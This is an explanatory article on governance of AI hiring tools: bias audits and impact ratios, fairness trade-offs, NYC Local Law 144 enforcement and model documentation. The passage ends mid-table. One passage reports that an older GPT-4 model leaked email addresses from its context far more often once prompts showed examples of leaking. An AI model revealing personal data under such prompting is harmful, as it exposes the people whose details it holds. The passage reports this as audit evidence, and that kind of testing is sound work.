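# Governance work in AI product development: bias audits, model documentation, safety reviews, escalation policies and customer disclosures

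## What governance work in an AI product consists of

Governance work is the testing, documenting, reviewing, escalating and disclosing that a company does so that it can responsibly release an AI product and keep it in use. It runs alongside product development, and the same people often do both. Researchers usually treat it as part of "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies do this work. In the earlier studies, much of it fell to individual enthusiasts, but since about 2023 companies have increasingly set up roles and procedures for it. In more than 120 of the studies, however, researchers noted that companies often give it lower priority than the rest of AI development.

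Governance work in an AI product consists of five tasks. In a bias audit, someone, usually an outsider, examines whether a system's results differ between groups of people. Model documentation records a model's intended use, test results and limits, in either a short model card or a longer system card. In a safety review, people with authority over the launch assess the product's risks and approve it, attach conditions or stop it. An escalation policy specifies which cases or concerns must go to a person with more authority, to whom, and how fast. A disclosure gives a customer or an affected person information about the use of AI, its role in a decision, or its limits.

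Suppose a company sells employers a hiring assistant. Employers use it to rank their job applicants, and a chat window answers applicants' questions about the job and the status of their applications. The assistant runs on a language model that the company licenses from an AI laboratory. Similar products exist. LinkedIn sells recruiters an AI agent named Hiring Assistant, which it made available worldwide after a first year with early customers (DeRose, *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year*, 2025).

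### Developer, deployer and scope

The company that sells the assistant is the developer, the party that builds or sells an AI system. The employer is the deployer, the party that uses the system on customers, applicants or staff. Neither has all the facts. The developer knows how it tested the ranking and which version is running, while the employer knows who applies and what its recruiters do with the list.

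One company can both develop and deploy AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an internal standard with one chapter for the AI that Microsoft develops and, for the first time, another for applications from other firms that it deploys. A developer can still face legal risk after selling its software to another company. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

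Many of the duties attach to consequential decisions, meaning decisions that affect a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance or health care. Rejecting an applicant is one. Sending her a reminder of the interview time is not. Between these lie harder cases, and Colorado's legislators tried to settle some of them in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). (ADMT is short for automated decision-making technology.)

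Under the Colorado act, software that ranks applicants can come under the duties even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The duties apply when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, and the legislators list ranking and scoring among the ways it can do so. This seems right, because a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications makes every choice herself but never sees the other 380 applicants.

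The chat window may fall outside Colorado's definition. The definition excludes software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A duty can therefore apply to only part of a product. A duty's scope, meaning the products, decisions and cases it applies to, depends on use as much as on design. If an employer began to score applicants on how they wrote in the chat, the chat window would lose its exemption.

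### From idea to release

For the hiring assistant, the five tasks divide up roughly like this:

| Task | What it produces | Who does it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | A table of selection rates by group | An outside auditor, with data from the developer | Employers, regulators, the developer's own reviewers |
| Model documentation | A card | The developer's engineers and product managers | Employers' personnel and legal staff |
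| Safety review | An approval, with or without conditions, or a refusal | Reviewers with authority over the launch | The product team |
| Escalation policy | A routing rule | The developer's support staff and the employer's recruiters | Applicants, and staff who meet a problem |
| Disclosure | A notice | The employer, with facts from the developer | Applicants |

Real companies are less orderly. Among the problems that Deng and colleagues collected is documentation that nobody clearly owns.

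Governance work starts before anyone writes code. If a product manager proposes software that ranks job applicants, the proposal already calls for a safety review because the ranking will affect who gets a job. At Microsoft, employees with a new generative AI project answer a few factual questions, and a tool then directs them to the requirements that apply. Some projects also need a Sensitive Uses review because they could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A hiring assistant would presumably qualify because of its effect on life opportunities. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through its pre-release reviews.

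Once the ranking works, an auditor can test it by running a batch of applications through the assistant and counting what share of each group it selects. The usual summary figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Meanwhile, the engineers write the model card. From January 2027, a developer in Colorado must give each deployer much of the information in such a card: the intended uses and known harmful ones, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review.

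The reviewers then read the audit and the card and decide which uses to approve. If the assistant does well on English-language applications for office jobs but nobody has tested it on applications in Spanish, they could approve it only for English-language office applications. Microsoft set a similar limit when it launched Copilot Health, a part of its Copilot chatbot for health questions and medical records. In May 2026 it opened the product to selected US users aged 18 and over, to match the group in the team's user research.

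Escalation rules have to be ready by launch day. An applicant might ask in the chat window whether she can have extra time in a test because of a disability, and a generated guess could harm her. A sensible rule sends the question to a named recruiter within one working day. Staff also need rules, so that a support agent who sees the same complaint about the ranking three times knows whom to tell.

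The last step is notifying applicants. In Colorado, the employer must tell them about the software before using it to influence the decision. After a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played and explain how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer. The employer can pass on the version number only if the developer has supplied it, so gaps in the developer's documentation limit what a rejected applicant can find out.

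### Where the tasks overlap

A single document can fall under two of these definitions. According to IBM's article on AI in recruiting, New York City requires companies to conduct bias audits of hiring systems and to disclose how the systems perform. A bias table on an employer's website is therefore both an audit result and a disclosure. It helps to distinguish the two because one can fail when the other doesn't. An employer may publish a careful audit on a page that applicants never find, or prominently display figures from a badly drawn sample.

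Suppose a model card includes the line "ranks applicants with gaps in their employment history lower than comparable applicants". The engineers have recorded a risk, but the safety reviewers still have to decide whether it is acceptable. Microsoft's rules for deploying other firms' applications call for teams to document the risk that remains after mitigation "along with the rationale for proceeding". A model card lacks that rationale, and if the company ships the product without one, it has described a fault without explaining why it accepted it.

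Test results leave a similar gap. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) show how their auditing firm turns a named risk into a grade. Their example is relevant to the chat window, which handles applicants' personal details. They took published results on how often GPT-4-0314, an older OpenAI model, revealed an email address that someone had put into its context. The rate was 0% when the prompt did not encourage a leak, 51% after one example of the model giving an address away, and 84% after three. The firm converts each rate into a severity score and grades on the worst, which gives an E, the bottom of its scale. An average of the three rates would have hidden how sharply leaks increase once the prompt includes such examples.

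Even an E does not stop a launch unless someone has decided beforehand what should follow from one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends decision rules that tie results to actions, such as blocking the release, requiring further review or opening an incident response, because even well-designed tests may otherwise fail to influence practice.

If a rejection notice has a link reading "ask for a person to look at this again", that text is a disclosure, and the escalation policy determines where the request goes and how soon someone must answer. The request should then lead to meaningful human review, in which a trained person looks at the case with the evidence, time and authority to change the outcome. A company can get the link and the routing right and still employ a reviewer who always confirms the system's ranking. The State Bar of California's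 *Artificial Intelligence and Bias in Recruitment and Hiring* (2026) warns of this habit, which it calls automation bias, in which employers assume that a computer's results are objective and stop questioning them.

### Why the work recurs

A finished audit describes one version of a product, in one use, on the people in the sample. Each of these can change.

The laboratory that supplies a product's language model will replace it, probably more than once a year, and bias can change with the model. Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models in the role of a hiring manager. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. GPT-4o-mini,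 from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap but favoured women by 5.8 points.

Only one model in the panel dates from 2023, so the claim that the favoured group changed between generations relies on a single earlier model. The researchers also tested the models with one fixed prompt, without the instructions and filters a developer would add. Even so, a developer that relied on its old audit when moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini could easily have been wrong about which group the assistant favoured.

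This is why version numbers matter in governance work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues tie each audit to the version of the risk taxonomy it used. In Colorado, developers must notify deployers of updates likely to affect the software's results in its intended use. In studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners reported trouble maintaining documents while models changed quickly.

A new use can make earlier governance work inadequate even if the model hasn't changed. People were already asking Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day before the company built Copilot Health. The dedicated product still got its own Sensitive Use review, and the team found risks specific to it. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, so an answer that is correct on the facts given could be unsafe. Similarly, if an employer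 used the hiring assistant to choose staff for redundancy, the old audit would not be enough, because it measured how the assistant ranked job applicants.

New groups of users are easier to miss. If a hospital buys the assistant and starts to recruit nurses who trained abroad, the audit table will have no row for them, so nothing in it will look wrong. According to the State Bar of California, when training data leave out a group, the tool can misclassify its members or omit qualified people from the rankings. As more employers use such tools, the process can become circular.

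An AI product's output can vary even when the product and the input stay the same. The same job application may rank ninth on Monday and fourteenth on Tuesday. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) lists such non-deterministic outputs among the risks that its earlier guidance on AI in hiring did not anticipate. Gao and colleagues switched this variation off for their experiment, which makes measurement cleaner, but a commercial product may well run with it on.

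Repeating the work takes less effort than doing it the first time. In the Eticas method, the definitions, severity thresholds and grading rules carry over from one audit to the next, while the auditor redoes the scoping, test runs and written findings. Work that repeats under fixed rules is also the obvious work to automate.

### Two questions about automation

Someone who asks "How much of this can we automate?" about the hiring assistant may mean how much the assistant is allowed to do alone under governance duties, such as whether it may reject an applicant before any person has looked at the application, or answer an applicant's question about disability. They may also mean how much of the governance work AI can do, including testing, documenting, reviewing, escalating and disclosing.

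Microsoft both limits what an AI product can do without approval and automates some of its governance work. Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. One internal tool sorts new projects based on answers to factual questions, and the company also runs automated safety tests. Its researchers have found that common ways of having one AI system grade another can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

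How much an AI product may do alone can differ widely from how much of its governance work is automated. One developer might automate nearly all of its bias testing but leave every rejection to a recruiter, while another might let its hiring assistant reject applicants on its own but have staff write each model card by hand. The two decisions also require different evidence. What the product may do alone depends largely on the law, the scope of its duties and the harm a wrong decision would cause. Whether to hand governance work to AI depends on how reliably AI performs each task and who is accountable for the result.

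A developer could automate part of its governance work by adding a second model that re-examines every rejection the first one produces. The second model might catch real errors, but its checks would not count as meaningful human review in Colorado, where the reviewer must be an individual with authority to override the decision.

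## Bias detection and bias audits

A bias audit starts with each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the system selects. Suppose an AI hiring assistant assesses 1,000 men and 800 women and selects 300 of the men and 184 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 23%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the women's impact ratio, 0.77.

### The four-fifths rule

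Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio for women in the example is just below that threshold. Eight more interviews would have raised their interview rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.80.

A low ratio is a reason to look more closely at the tool, but the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of federal workplace law, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows says the underlying question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.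 Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, the doctrine behind the ratio.

The ratio varies widely in small groups. In a group of 25 applicants, with the top group's rate still at 30%, the ratio is 0.80 if the assistant selects six people and 0.67 if it selects five, so one decision can move the ratio below the threshold. Even if each of the 25 had exactly a 30% chance of selection, the assistant would pick five or fewer by chance about 19% of the time.

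New York City's own example has the same problem. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations for the city's bias audits and includes a hypothetical audit. In the tables for sex and for race, no impact ratio is below 0.84. The only ratio below 0.8 is in the table that combines the two, at 0.789 for Native American women. The example has 17 of them, and selecting one more would raise their ratio to 0.90. Combining sex and race can reveal a disadvantage that the separate tables hide, but it also divides the sample into groups too small to judge.

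Large groups have the opposite problem. If the assistant selected 30% of 1,000 men and 25% of 800 women, it would pass with a ratio of 0.83, even though chance would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. Auditors can avoid both mistakes by reporting a significance test with the ratio.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares selection rates or rejection rates. If a tool selects 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of selection rates is a comfortable 0.84, but members of the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

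### When the tool gives a score

Many hiring tools score or rank applicants and let the employer decide how far down the list to read. For these tools, New York City uses a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

In a hypothetical pool of 400 applicants, half men and half women, a recruiter reads only the 20 applications with the highest scores. 100 men and 100 women score above the median, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the top 20 consists of 15 men and 5 women, so the recruiter reads 7.5% of the men's applications and 2.5% of the women's, a ratio of 0.33. The city's measure misses this gap because it counts only whether each applicant scored above the median.

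An audit that compares scores around the median can also flag a gap that makes no difference to an employer who interviews only the few highest-scoring candidates. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores. A developer could do this with little extra work, since it already has the scores. It could also ask each employer where it sets its cut-off.

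### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't show whether the people selected could do the job. If an auditor knows, or thinks she knows, which applicants were suitable, she can also require equal error rates or calibration. Error rates are equal when the tool wrongly rejects the same share of suitable applicants in every group and wrongly selects the same share of unsuitable ones. Calibration means that a given score means the same thing for everyone. If 70% of the men who score 0.7 are suitable, then 70% of the women who score 0.7 should be too.

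Both demands sound fair, but they generally conflict when groups differ in their base rate, the share of members who are suitable. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable, and the tool selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable and selected | 40 | 16 |
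| Unsuitable and selected | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are identical, but a recruiter who interviews the selected applicants will find four in five suitable in group A and only one in two in group B. Selection is therefore weaker evidence of suitability in group B. The tool also fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.64. For four in five of those selected in group B to be suitable, while still finding 16 of the 20 suitable people there, the tool would have to select only four unsuitable ones. It would then select 5% of unsuitable applicants in group B, compared with 20% in group A.

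No cleverer tool would escape this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, set out an identity that links the quantities. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of those selected who are suitable, FPR for the share of unsuitable people selected, and FNR for the share of suitable people rejected. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable person.

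Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated. They also required suitable people to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and unsuitable people to have the same average score, x, in both groups. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it, so py + (1 − p)x = p, where p is the base rate, the share of the group that is suitable. This rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect predictor, which gives every suitable person a 1 and every unsuitable person a 0.

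Both papers grew out of a dispute over software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, where researchers can at least observe who is arrested again. In hiring, nobody can calculate the full error rates, because an employer learns how well the people it hired perform but almost nothing about those it rejected. The base rates may also be skewed. If "suitable" means "got good ratings from past managers", and those managers were biased, the difference in base rates partly reflects their bias. These problems are probably why auditors of hiring tools mostly fall back on selection rates, which require only a list of applicants and outcomes. But a company that publishes an impact ratio has still chosen one idea of fairness over others, and it ought to explain the choice.

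### Testing language models in pairs

Gao and colleagues' comparison of 14 models as hiring managers was a paired test, in which the two profiles in each pair differed only in name. Testers can also change a stated group instead. Because nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the answers across thousands of pairs must come from that change. Testing a human recruiter this way is hard, but the method predates the models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and found that those with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

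Testing a model's choices is a better way to detect bias than questioning it about social groups, because a model can give neutral answers and still make choices that follow stereotypes.

Paired tests and impact ratios detect different things. Suppose the hiring assistant marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history. Both copies in a paired test have the same gap, so the test finds no bias. But if women in the real applicant pool have taken more career breaks than men, their selection rate will be lower, and only the impact ratio will show it. A paired test with many thousands of pairs can detect a difference of two percentage points, such as 30% versus 28%, but the impact ratio would be 0.93 and the audit would raise no concern. A developer should run both and should not treat a clean result from one as evidence about the other.

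Names are also an imperfect stand-in for race because they can suggest age or social class. Stating race directly removes that ambiguity, but real applications seldom state it.

### Biases that standard audits do not look for

Most audits look at decisions already known to be sensitive, such as hiring and lending. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) instead looked at everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, a US government survey of how people spend their days. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turn each activity into a small dilemma with two reasonable options, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They then had the model play 20 different characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and compared how often each group chose each option.

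Statistically significant gaps appeared in 506 scenarios, covering all 17 of the survey's main areas of life. Only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. Every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Across 20 scenarios that offered a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters.

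An AI agent that assumes its Native American user prefers informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, and text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Each choice is trivial on its own, but together they would leave the user with fewer records to support a refund request or an appeal.

The researchers searched specifically for gaps, so the 506 cases don't show how common such gaps are. When a scenario showed none, they could generate a replacement up to three times, and they did not adjust their significance threshold for the extra attempts. With four tries at a 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive can be nearly one in five. Some of the cases are presumably flukes, but probably not most, because when the team reran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in the same order more than 92% of the time. A more serious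 doubt is whether an agent that serves a real person behaves like a model told to play a character.

To help decide which of the hundreds of gaps to look into, the team showed pairs of cases to 500 US adults, who made 8,010 choices about which deserved review first. Individuals agreed only slightly more often than chance (52.9% on repeated pairs), although some cases stood out once the researchers pooled the choices. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. For race and gender, the size of the gap hardly mattered. People cared more about high stakes and about cases in which every member of a group made the same choice.

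Participants also failed to flag stereotypes they believed. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look frightened, but another thought "it definitely fits". A company that asks its users to report bias can expect them to miss stereotypes in the same way, so it shouldn't rank problems by the number of complaints alone.

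For the hiring assistant, this matters mostly in the chat window. No one is selected or rejected there, so an auditor can't calculate the selection rates that the standard method requires. The chat could still steer some applicants towards a phone call and others towards a written request.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision.

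The duty falls on the employer, although the software vendor usually has the data. A vendor may arrange an audit and share it with all its customers. An auditor does not count as independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if during the audit it works for the vendor or the employer or has a financial interest in either. Auditors do not need anyone's approval (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), so the company with the most to lose from a bad result may choose the auditor and presumably pays for the audit.

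Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool has treated real candidates. They may pool records from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling makes the sample larger, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer selects 40% of 900 men and 40% of 900 women, while a small one selects 40% of 100 men and 20% of 100 women. The small employer may publish the pooled ratio of 0.95, although its own ratio is 0.50.

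If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, which is any data other than historical data. The city has set no standard for statistical significance or test data. It does not let auditors guess candidates' race or sex from other information, such as their names, so people who decline to state them are left out of the ratios.

The published summary must include:

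- the date of the audit and the date the employer began to use the tool
- the source of the data, with an explanation
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category of sex, race and the two combined
- the number of people whose category is unknown

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's audits do not cover age or disability, so they contain no figures on older applicants like those in the Workday case.

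New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Null Compliance* that an employer that used an unaudited tool for a whole year would owe at most about $547,500.

The city requires an audit and a published table but does not penalize a bad result. An employer whose table shows many low ratios may keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination. In the department's second worked example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit".

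### Do published audits reduce bias?

The case for Local Law 144 is that publicity will push employers and vendors to reduce bias, which the law itself does not do. Employers will audit their tools and publish the results, applicants will avoid employers with bad figures, and vendors will improve their tools to keep their customers. There is some precedent. Alexander and colleagues recall that vendors of facial analysis software reduced their disparities after outside researchers publicly named them. Those researchers had tested each company's product on the same set of faces, so anyone could compare the results. For New York's audits to work similarly, covered employers must publish their results, the results must be informative, the duties must be clear, and someone must enforce them. There have been problems with each of these conditions.

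#### Do covered employers publish?

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 5% and 3%. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 until November 2024 and found audits for roughly 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software.

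A missing audit may mean that the law did not apply. Tracking software doesn't always score anyone, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to fall under the law. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one be required to have an audit. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit may have no tool covered by the law, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have sent its notices by email. It may also have done an audit and decided on legal advice not to publish it.

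The 5% figure is therefore not a compliance rate, and it would be wrong to accuse the other 373 employers of anything. But if most of them have no audit because the law doesn't require one, the law cannot use publicity to reduce bias in their tools.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor results. Publishing a low ratio could help an applicant who sues, or attract a federal investigation, and either could cost far more than the city's fines. If employers with poor results tend to withhold them, the published figures will make the tools look better than they are. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

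#### Are the results informative?

Gerchick and colleagues assembled every audit they could find, 116 of them in 44 reports. More than half (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96% figure because each audit contains many ratios. The city's categories yield 23 per audit: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Because many of the categories are small, some of the low ratios will be due to chance.

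Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range within which each ratio could lie if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 800 women, the reported ratio was 0.77. If there were also 200 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.28. It would be 0.61 if the tool rejected all 200, making the women's selection rate 184 out of 1,000, and 1.28 if the tool selected them all.

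By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this is a worst case, because unknown applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure seems the better guide, but it is still high enough that a table of healthy ratios should not reassure anyone if many applicants are missing from it.

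Some test data had no visible connection to the tool. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another audit every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such audits were a minority, since 16% of the reports used test data, while 75% used historical data and the rest were unclear. But because of the pooling problem, readers often could not tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that posted the audit. Several employers posted what seemed to be the same results for the same vendor's tools.

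Companies have still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

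#### Are the duties clear?

Auditors have also calculated impact ratios differently. The city's definition divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so a ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the 116 audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people with experience of the law, including auditors. The interviewees disagreed about who could be a legitimate auditor and what the job involved. Auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors, and some feared that the room for interpretation would let companies pick out favourable results. *Auditing Work* also traces how industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool while the city was drafting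 its rules. Sixteen interviews can't establish how widespread these problems are, but they help explain the odd results in the published tables, since auditors who can't get the records will use test data instead.

#### Does anyone enforce them?

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had an enforcement workbook for such checks and access to technical experts in another city office,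 but had used neither.

These 17 possible breaches are unproven. All 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published an audit, so they were trying to comply, or at least appeared to be. The comparison shows that the department checked carelessly, but it doesn't cover employers with no audit at all.

The department relied on complaints to find those, and received two in the whole period, as Hoodline (2026) reported. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and three quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would have limited use, because an applicant who gets no notice has little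 reason to suspect that software screened her.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the city's response is specific. The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected arguably the most important ones: to find out why complaints were so rare, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and to investigate fully the potential breaches that the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had this power but seldom used it.

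The city's general approach has changed since then. Its consumer commissioner, Sam Levine, took over the department early in 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to list any hiring tools that the law might cover. In the autumn, Levine described an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). It is less certain that the change will extend to bias audits, because much of the department's recent work concerns prices and subscriptions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools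 affect employees.

#### What would happen if all this worked?

Even if every covered employer published a sound audit and the city checked each one, an applicant who read the table would have little to act on. The employer must tell her how to request an alternative process but doesn't have to offer one. She also can't compare the tool with a human recruiter, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. She might do better with a tool whose impact ratio for her group is 0.78 than with a manager whose ratio is 0.60.

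Vendors are more likely to respond, since an employer choosing between two products can ask for both audits. But the audits would have to be comparable, as the tests of facial analysis software were. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to reuse the earlier period's data, and without version numbers the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had. There is no good evidence yet on whether Local Law 144 has reduced bias in hiring, because the published tables are too few and too inconsistent.

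Several of the remedies that Gerchick and colleagues propose would cost little: a public register of audits, a version number for each tool, a range for each ratio to account for missing data, and measures that reflect the cut-offs employers actually use. They also propose that employers register an audit before they start using a tool. A register would make audits easier to find and compare, but it would do little about null compliance, because an employer that had decided the law didn't cover its software would have no audit to register.

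## Model documentation

An impact ratio is useful only to someone who knows which version of the tool the auditor tested, whose applications the auditor used, and what kind of job they were for. Developers can record these facts in four main kinds of document.

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset: why and how its creators made it, and what it contains | The dataset's creators | Developers who may train or test a model on it |
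| Model card | One trained model: its intended use, test results and limits | The model's developer | Buyers, software developers, regulators |
| System card | A model or a whole product, with its safety tests and safeguards | The developer, at release | Customers, outside researchers, regulators |
| Technical file | A regulated system, in enough detail to check it against the law | The developer | Regulators and official assessors |

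Datasheets come from electronics, where manufacturers publish the operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses of each component. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data, in which a dataset's creators answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it.

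Suppose the developer of the hiring assistant tuned its ranking on 60,000 old applications, each with the recruiter's decision. The datasheet questions cover where the data came from, whether the sample represents a larger population, and whether the people in it consented. If all the applications went to three employers in one city, an engineer who wanted to reuse them for nursing jobs would learn this from the datasheet before training anything.

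Model cards and system cards are easy to confuse. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) cites the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which uses "system card" for disclosures about an entire AI system, which often includes several models and other components. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, used a router to send each request to a faster model or a reasoning model. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety evaluations and the decision to release it.

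The distinction matters when only one layer changes. If the hiring assistant's developer adds web access to the chat window, the laboratory's card for the language model stays accurate, but the product has new risks.

### A card for the hiring assistant

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a card of one to two pages with nine fields. For the hiring assistant, the entries might look like this:

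| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3.2, October 2026, with the name and version of the licensed language model and an address for reporting faults |
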